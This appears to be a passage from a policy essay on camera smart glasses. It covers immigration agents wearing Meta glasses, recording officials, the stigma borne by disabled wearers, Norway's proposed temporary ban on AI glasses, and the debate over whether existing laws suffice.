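A US Customs and Border Protection agent wore Meta's glasses to an immigration raid outside a Home Depot in Los Angeles on 30 June 2025. 404 Media verified photos and videos of the agent but couldn't confirm whether he had recorded anything (*A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid*). In a later case, 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* describes images of an agent with the recording light on, although the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) forbids officers to record with personal devices.

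The light worked as Meta intended, and people at the raid saw it. But someone at risk of arrest is unlikely to tell an armed agent to take his glasses off. *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026) reports that people had spotted immigration agents wearing the glasses in at least six states by May 2026. *Immigration agents wearing Meta’s AI glasses is a huge red flag* (The Independent, 2026) says protesters feared that the footage would help the government crack down on its opponents.

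An August memo told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) staff not to wear Meta glasses at work. It was meant to protect sensitive information, so it is poor evidence that public disapproval worked. ICE also wants its own glasses. Engadget's *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* cites budget documents that describe glasses with "biometric identification capabilities", and Gioino puts the request at $7.5 million. According to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses to ‘Supplement’ Its Facial Recognition*, the glasses would supplement Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers scan a person's face to check citizenship. A person at a raid might then face fewer personal cameras but more official ones that can identify them.

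### Recording the people in charge

We know about the agents' glasses because bystanders photographed and filmed them, presumably without asking. Under a norm against recording people without permission, both the bystanders and the agents would have been in the wrong. Basu similarly argues that covert filming can be socially valuable when it captures violence.

Officials sometimes appeal to a norm against being recorded. In July 2025, Kristi Noem, who then ran DHS, listed videotaping agents on operations as violence against them. Six months later, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. DHS said he had approached officers with a handgun, but bystanders' videos showed him holding up a phone as he approached. Without the videos, the official account would have been much harder to challenge.

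Most people who document abuse use phones, so a stigma against camera glasses alone wouldn't hinder them much. It would matter more to someone who can't hold a phone, or who wants to keep filming after an officer orders people to show their hands. The Delhi protest shows why a blanket rule for or against filming would be a mistake. The protesters had good reason not to want strangers filming them, but they might also have needed a recording if the police had attacked them. A norm could allow for both by depending on who is being filmed and what they are doing, though this is harder to teach than "no cameras".

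### When the stigma falls on disabled wearers

People are more tolerant of a face-worn device if they know that the wearer is disabled. For *The AT Effect* ("AT" stands for assistive technology), Profita, Albaghli and colleagues (2016) asked 1,200 people about somebody using Google Glass in public, varying what respondents knew about the wearer and the purpose. *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility* (Goodman, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which shares an author with that study, summarises the results. Respondents found the use of Glass more acceptable when the wearer had dark glasses and a white cane than when nothing suggested a disability. They also found it more acceptable when they learned that Glass was helping the wearer navigate public transport than when the wearer was checking email.

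The experiment measured opinions about a scene, not how people treat a stranger, and it predates the nickname "pervert glasses". Still, it suggests that stigma depends partly on what bystanders think the device is for. Goodman and colleagues point out that relying on this is difficult because many disabled people don't want a device that draws attention to their disability. They ask how wearers could disclose the device's purpose only when they want to.

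*NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of a phone app that helps people with low vision find their way outdoors, shows that users disagree about whether the app should reveal their condition. Eight participants liked that it didn't. One found carrying a white cane embarrassing because "everyone looks at you". But another, who had to show his cane to explain himself after bumping into a pedestrian, wanted the app to signal his condition on demand. Two participants were less comfortable using the app in public, and concerns about phone use included appearing to be filming.

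Similarly, *WhatsAI* (2025), a paper with a blind co-author, lists the inconspicuous hardware and fashionable frame among the attractions of Ray-Ban Metas. This complicates the case for making the camera easier to see, because the design that lets a pickup artist film unnoticed also spares a blind wearer unwanted stares.

In Romiley, near Manchester, the optometrist Aled Brassington says that most of the people who buy Ray-Ban Metas from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer who can barely read uses them to read aloud the small print on medicine packets. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) describes a letter he sent to the *Guardian* that August, in which he wrote that a week of hostile coverage had made his patients worry that strangers would assume the worst of them. Brassington profits from selling the glasses, and his customers aren't typical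 of all buyers.

Colin Hughes, a disabled former BBC producer who can't hold a phone or use its screen in the usual way, uses smart glasses to make video calls and take family photographs. In Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026), he argues that stigma can restrict access "before any government passes a law", because disabled people may stop wearing the glasses in public and manufacturers may abandon camera features. Hughes accepts that the harm to women is real and supports a clearer recording light, with a sound where appropriate. But he opposes a proposal to require a spoken command before recording, because some disabled people can't speak and voice assistants don't reliably understand others.

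The glasses' low price makes them hard to replace. Ashka Goyal, a blind fashion student, told Rebelo that they work far better than her OrCam MyEye Pro. That specialist device cost her 450,000 rupees, about 11 times the price of second-generation Ray-Ban Metas in India. However, a blind woman in CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community* found that the glasses read a restaurant menu perfectly but couldn't then tell her the price of a dish.

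Some people with memory problems need a device that keeps a record, which may be the feature bystanders like least. Live captions, by contrast, can help a deaf person even if the glasses delete the words straight away. Goodman and colleagues ask how far back a memory aid's record should go, given that it also includes information about other people. A bystander who would happily let the glasses read out a menu may not want them to keep a record of a conversation for years.

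Some disability advocates are unimpressed by Meta's own use of these arguments. Tech Policy Press notes that an internal Meta memo on facial recognition described a plan to introduce the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind. It also quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". The German journalist Köver (2026) makes a similar judgement in the headline *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind").

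### Which failures could better norms repair?

Better norms could help disabled wearers most, because the harm to them comes largely from strangers' assumptions. People could judge a wearer by his behavior, such as following a woman who has told him to go away, and not just by the device he wears. Bystanders seem capable of this. Goodman and colleagues cite a workplace study in which sighted people were more comfortable sharing personal information with visually impaired colleagues who used a head-worn device as an aid than with sighted colleagues. A signal that the wearer can turn on when asked might also help strangers, though pickup artists would soon learn to fake it.

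Norms could also make others more likely to support someone who objects to being filmed. A shop manager could back a cashier who refuses to serve somebody filming her, and other passengers could speak up for a woman trying to get away from a wearer. Viewers could stop rewarding the videos. None of this would help a woman if neither she nor anyone nearby noticed the camera, and she would still need Instagram or TikTok to remove the footage.

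Unequal power explains most of the other failures. Amazon's drivers knew about the cameras in their vans, people at the raid saw the agent's recording light, and Sama's workers told journalists what they had watched. More awareness or better manners wouldn't have given any of them the power to stop the recording. The drivers would need a union or a law that let them refuse the cameras without losing their jobs.

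## When does backlash become law?

So far, the backlash against camera glasses has produced a lot of official advice and little binding law. Norway's government went further than most in October 2026, when it promised a temporary ban on the glasses in places such as schools, beaches and gyms. In late November it was still writing the bill, so the ban was not yet in force.

### Norway's change of mind

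In June 2026 Kirsti Bergstø, who leads Norway's Socialist Left Party (SV), demanded a ban on Meta's glasses. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung of the Labour Party, had already told parliament that existing law protected people well enough against illegal surveillance, according to Digi.no's *SV vil forby Meta-briller*. On 9 July, ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026) reported that she considered a ban out of the question.

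Less than three months later, the government announced one. Some of the pressure had come from other public officials. At the end of July, Line Coll, who heads Norway's data protection authority, asked parliament to consider halting sales pending a study. She told the magazine Juristen, in remarks carried by Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet*, that it was "a bit passive and reactive" just to say that current rules apply. In August the education minister asked municipalities to ban the glasses in schools, and several did. The bank DNB made its own rules for staff because it found no law on using the glasses.

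SV meanwhile began drafting a motion to ban AI glasses. In Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*, an SV member of parliament calls the government's policy of waiting for the EU "a very risky experiment".

Tung then made some concessions. In a press release of 25 August, *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), her ministry said she wanted stricter regulation, promised an expert group and urged employers to consider their own guidelines. CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* reports that she suggested the new rules might ban features such as facial recognition of other people in public. She still didn't want to ban the glasses themselves.

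Tung left the government in September. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, also of Labour, soon said he was considering a ban on AI glasses, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller* reports. The teachers' union and several parties wanted a ban in schools and kindergartens as soon as possible, according to Kommunal Rapport's *Utdanningsforbundet vil ha raskt forbud mot KI-briller* (2026).

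The change of minister makes it harder to say how much the backlash achieved. Micaelsen belonged to the same party as Tung and had much the same evidence, but came to the opposite conclusion about a ban. However, Tung had stopped arguing that the existing rules were enough before she left. So the pressure probably moved the government towards regulation, and the new minister turned that into a ban.

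### What the ban would cover

On 5 October, the government announced plans for a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and an expert group that will advise on "lasting, national regulation" (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). The ban would end once parliament had a permanent replacement.

Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026) lists the places the minister had in mind for a temporary ban on AI glasses, including parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, amusement parks, playgrounds, schools, kindergartens, youth clubs, health institutions, and gyms with changing rooms and showers. The government was also considering universities.

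Fortune's *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds concerts and sporting events. Its headline is wrong to call the ban "total", because the government told reporters that it was not proposing a total ban and that people should still be able to use the glasses privately and in some other places. A woman could film her children with them at home, but might have to take them off at the playground.

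Streets, buses and restaurants aren't on the list, although the ministry also mentions places "where the public moves about", which parliament could interpret broadly. If the final law leaves streets out, it won't cover many of the encounters that pickup artists film. The list does include changing rooms, where phone bans have lasted, and beaches, although Asbury Park's Kodak ban on its beach did not last.

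The government plans exceptions for vulnerable groups and for uses that benefit society. Micaelsen mentioned blind people, whose national association had pressed for an exemption. SV would exempt glasses that count as assistive devices, but this is hard to do because a blind person and a voyeur may own the same model of Ray-Bans. Exempting the model would cover both, so the law would have to exempt the person, and someone at the playground would have to ask a blind wearer for proof that he qualifies.

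The proposal affected the market before it became law. The next day, Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026) reported that Norway's Consumer Council had asked optician chains to stop selling the glasses until the authorities decided whether they should be legal. The chains could refuse, but they then risked selling customers glasses that they might soon be unable to wear in museums.

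Meta's head of wearables, Alex Himel, met Norwegian journalists on 19 November. *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud* (Resvoll, 2026) reported that the company was "not particularly enthusiastic" about the ban and that Himel hoped it would take account of people who get great value from the glasses. Four days later, Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) reported that several universities had started work on their own guidelines while the government worked on its bill.

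The bill has a reasonable chance of passing. Labour governs without a majority, but SV wants to stop sales until there are rules and the Centre Party wants a ban around children. The three parties could still disagree about details, such as which devices count as AI glasses.

### Official steps that bind fewer people

Other authorities have mostly stopped at advice or at rules for their own premises. In November 2026 the Dutch privacy authority advised people not to buy smart glasses after studying six types. It can't ban them outright, because it enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which governs how people and companies handle personal data and doesn't let a regulator withdraw a product from sale because bystanders dislike it. In most cases the Dutch authority also can't act alone against Meta, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin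 and the Irish regulator takes the lead.

The advice may still discourage some buyers. People who didn't know that others objected to the glasses have now heard it from an official body, and anyone who buys a pair anyway can't easily tell friends that they weren't warned.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has commissioned a report on the "social acceptability" of the glasses. Regulators can use such a report when they decide which uses are fair, but it does not create an offence. If the Board later issued guidelines, companies would know how regulators interpret the GDPR, but courts could still disagree.

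Australia's review and rules concern wearable recorders in government workplaces. A civil servant who ignores the rules could face discipline at work but can still wear recording glasses on the train home.

American states can pass criminal laws, but governors can veto the bills. In February, a California senator proposed outlawing disabling the recording light. The state's legislature later passed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. The governor vetoed it the week before Norway's announcement. Filming people undressing remains a crime in California under existing law.

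| Official step | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's proposal, October 2026 | Would ban the glasses temporarily in selected places | Nobody until parliament passes a bill, then wearers in those places |
| Norway's appeal to employers, August 2026 | Asks them to consider their own guidelines | Nobody, unless an employer adopts a rule |
| Dutch privacy authority's advice | Tells people not to buy smart glasses | Nobody |
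| European Data Protection Board's report | Examines social acceptability | Nobody |
| Australia's workplace rules | Restrict wearable recorders on government premises | People in those workplaces |
| California's vetoed bill | Would have penalised recording in places people consider private | Nobody |

### What law adds to a norm

Norway's temporary ban would mainly add a penalty, which can deter people who ignore disapproval. A man who makes harassment videos doesn't care what strangers on the beach think of him, but he may care about a fine. The ban would also help a museum guard, who could point to the law instead of arguing about house rules.

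Laws can also put duties on manufacturers. If Norway banned facial recognition of strangers in public, as Tung suggested, Meta would have to build its software differently, and no bystander would need to spot anything. Amazon left Familiar Faces out of Illinois, which shows that this can work well when the penalties are high enough.

Law's main advantage over social pressure is that it can reach data that bystanders never see. People in a pub could not have found out by watching the wearer that contractors in Kenya were viewing footage from the glasses. A regulator can demand a company's records, and a court can make it hand over internal documents. Norway's ban on wearing the glasses in certain places would not provide either power, so oversight of the data would depend mostly on what the expert group recommends later.

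The GDPR, which Norway also applies, gives people some rights over such data, but it exempts what people do purely for personal or household purposes. The EU's highest court held in 2014 that a homeowner couldn't rely on this exemption for a fixed camera that also covered the street. A wearer who posts a stranger's face to a public account can't rely on it either. But someone who films the beach and keeps the clip in a private album may have a good argument that the exemption applies, and the people in the clip won't know to ask for a copy.

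Other Norwegian laws leave similar gaps. It is a crime to secretly record other people's conversations, but not a conversation one is taking part in. Publishing someone's portrait normally requires consent, but taking it in public usually doesn't. A 1903 New York law made a similar distinction between taking a picture and using it.

### What law still needs from norms

Police won't patrol every beach for the glasses, so they will depend on lifeguards, teachers and other visitors to notice them, know that they are forbidden, and report them or say something. Even a large fine has little effect if people rarely report the offence. To use invented figures, suppose the fine is 5,000 kroner and one forbidden outing in 1,000 ends in a fine. The expected penalty is then 5 kroner an outing, which would deter almost nobody. If more reports raised the rate to one in 50, the expected penalty would be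 100 kroner.

A ban would also depend on most people complying without being watched. Norway banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2004, when about a quarter of adults smoked every day. Smokers complied, and they only had to step outside for a few minutes. Other customers could also smell a cigarette if someone broke the rule. But visitors to a museum that bans smart glasses may not notice someone wearing them, and the wearer may need the lenses to see the paintings.

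People also need to agree roughly on what the offence is. If Norwegians think the offence is filming children at a playground, they may ignore a father who wears the glasses there to listen to a podcast, even though he is breaking the law. The ranchers of Shasta County settled disputes by their own rules whether the law classed their land as open or closed range. If a ban covers too much harmless behaviour, people could likewise enforce only the part they believe in.

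But a law can help create that agreement. In Bicchieri's terms, an announcement that everybody hears changes what people think others expect of them. The bystander who kept quiet on the train because nobody else seemed to mind now knows that parliament objects. This effect doesn't require many fines, though it would fade if people saw the glasses on every beach and no one did anything about them.

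### The case against rules for one device

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the panic-cycle thesis, opposes new rules written for smart glasses. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) calls them premature. All 50 American states have laws on recording conversations, many dating from the 1960s, and health privacy rules already govern electronic data in medical settings. Someone who uses the glasses to spy on people undressing or to harass them can already face prosecution for voyeurism or harassment, as they could with any other camera.

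Ambrose also objects to singling out glasses when a bad actor could livestream from a phone all day without a warning light. People complained about cameras and later about camera phones, and the public came to accept both. Police body cameras also met resistance in the 2010s. On this view, a ban written during a panic would mostly hurt people who use the glasses to translate a conversation or avoid an obstacle.

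The article concedes one problem, which is that people sell accessories that cover the recording light without triggering Meta's detection system. Ambrose suggests treating these as American law treats signal jammers and as many states treat covers that hide license plates from toll cameras. The proposal is sensible, but it is itself a rule about a particular kind of device, and many places would need new legislation to adopt it. It also wouldn't help a woman who doesn't notice a working light.

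The existing laws are weaker than the list makes them sound. Federal law and most states let people record any conversation they take part in, so a pickup artist who films himself talking to a woman generally commits no wiretapping offence under those laws. The health privacy rules bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and don't stop a visitor from filming the waiting room. Voyeurism laws usually protect people who are undressed or in a private place. The police in Brighton couldn't help Oonagh because she was in public and fully clothed.

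ITIF could reply that some of these gaps exist for good reasons. A person who secretly records a landlord's threats or a manager's racist remarks may need the recording to prove what happened, and a ban on all secret recording would protect the landlord or manager. The gaps also apply to phones, so if covertly filming a stranger and publishing the result ought to be illegal, a legislature can ban it for every camera.

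Such a rule would avoid an obvious defect in Norway's approach. A ban on AI glasses wouldn't stop someone from taking a Looki L1 clip-on camera to the playground. Tung herself noted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* that companies were also building cameras and microphones into earbuds and caps. The narrower the ban's definition, the easier it will be to buy a device it doesn't cover. Norwegian officials said the temporary ban would give them time to decide which devices permanent rules should cover.

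Supporters of device-specific rules answer that a general law against covert filming works only after the harm, and only if the victim finds out. A rule against wearing the glasses in a changing room applies before anyone has filmed anything, and staff can enforce it without proving that the glasses were recording. New York's courts are a better example of this than Ambrose, because they had forbidden recording for decades and still decided that they needed a separate ban on the glasses. The article instead cites their ban as an example of old rules adapting, since the courts also forbid recording with phones.

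The strongest evidence for ITIF's opponents comes from Norway. Ambrose's long-term remedy is a comprehensive American privacy law, which Congress has debated for years without passing. Norway passed a general privacy law in 2000 and replaced it with the GDPR's rules in 2018, but the official in charge of enforcing them still thought parliament should consider halting sales. Her view is more persuasive than a campaigner's because she was admitting the limits of her own powers.

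Coll was calling for a thorough study because nobody had done one, and ITIF can still fairly object that the government has promised a ban before its expert group has studied anything. The government could have asked the data protection authority to bring a few test cases first. If the authority won them, Norway might not need the ban, and if it lost, parliament would know exactly which gap in the law to fill.

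My reading of the evidence would be easier to defend if any country had tried both approaches.

 Norway could come close to that if parliament let the ban lapse in some places and kept it in others.

### Early law and late law

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is hard.

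A temporary ban is one way out of this dilemma because it keeps use low while the experts work. Parliament can then still choose a strict permanent rule without taking the glasses away from a large share of the population. In the worked example with a tipping point, a year of extra penalties pushed use down, and it stayed down after the penalties ended. Norway's ban could establish a norm in the same way. People might keep taking their glasses off at the beach after it ended because they had got used to nobody wearing them there.

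Opponents can object that this makes the ban less temporary than it looks. If shops stop stocking the glasses and developers ignore the Norwegian market, few people will buy them and discover good uses for them, so the experts will find few users to ask about the benefits.

Temporary restraints can also fail by only delaying the technology. San Diego switched off its streetlight cameras until it had rules for them, then approved more capable cameras three years later. If Norway's government lost interest, it could let the ban expire without replacing it, and manufacturers would have had time to make the cameras smaller.

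Norway may also be acting later than it seems. Meta's glasses were already on sale there, and more people can buy them each month that passes without a bill. Owners of prescription models would lose the most from a ban and have the best reason to lobby for exceptions. A sales ban would have limited the number of owners more directly, but Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose free-trade rules require governments to justify banning a product that neighbouring countries sell. Coll's authority hadn't examined whether those rules would allow a sales ban. A rule about where people can wear the glasses is probably easier to justify.

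A law can still work after a habit has spread, as Norway's smoking ban shows. Norwegians had smoked in bars for generations when parliament banned it, and the habit was far more common than camera glasses are now. But the ban followed decades of research on tobacco, and everyone in a bar could tell who was smoking. Saudi Arabia had neither advantage when it banned camera phones within a few years of their first appearance, and it later dropped the ban.

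If Norway passes its ban, researchers could compare sales and reported incidents there with those in Sweden and Denmark, where people have similar incomes and can buy the same glasses. Sales would show whether the law discouraged buyers, but to find out whether it created a norm, researchers would have to return to the beaches and museums after the ban expired and count how many people still took their glasses off.
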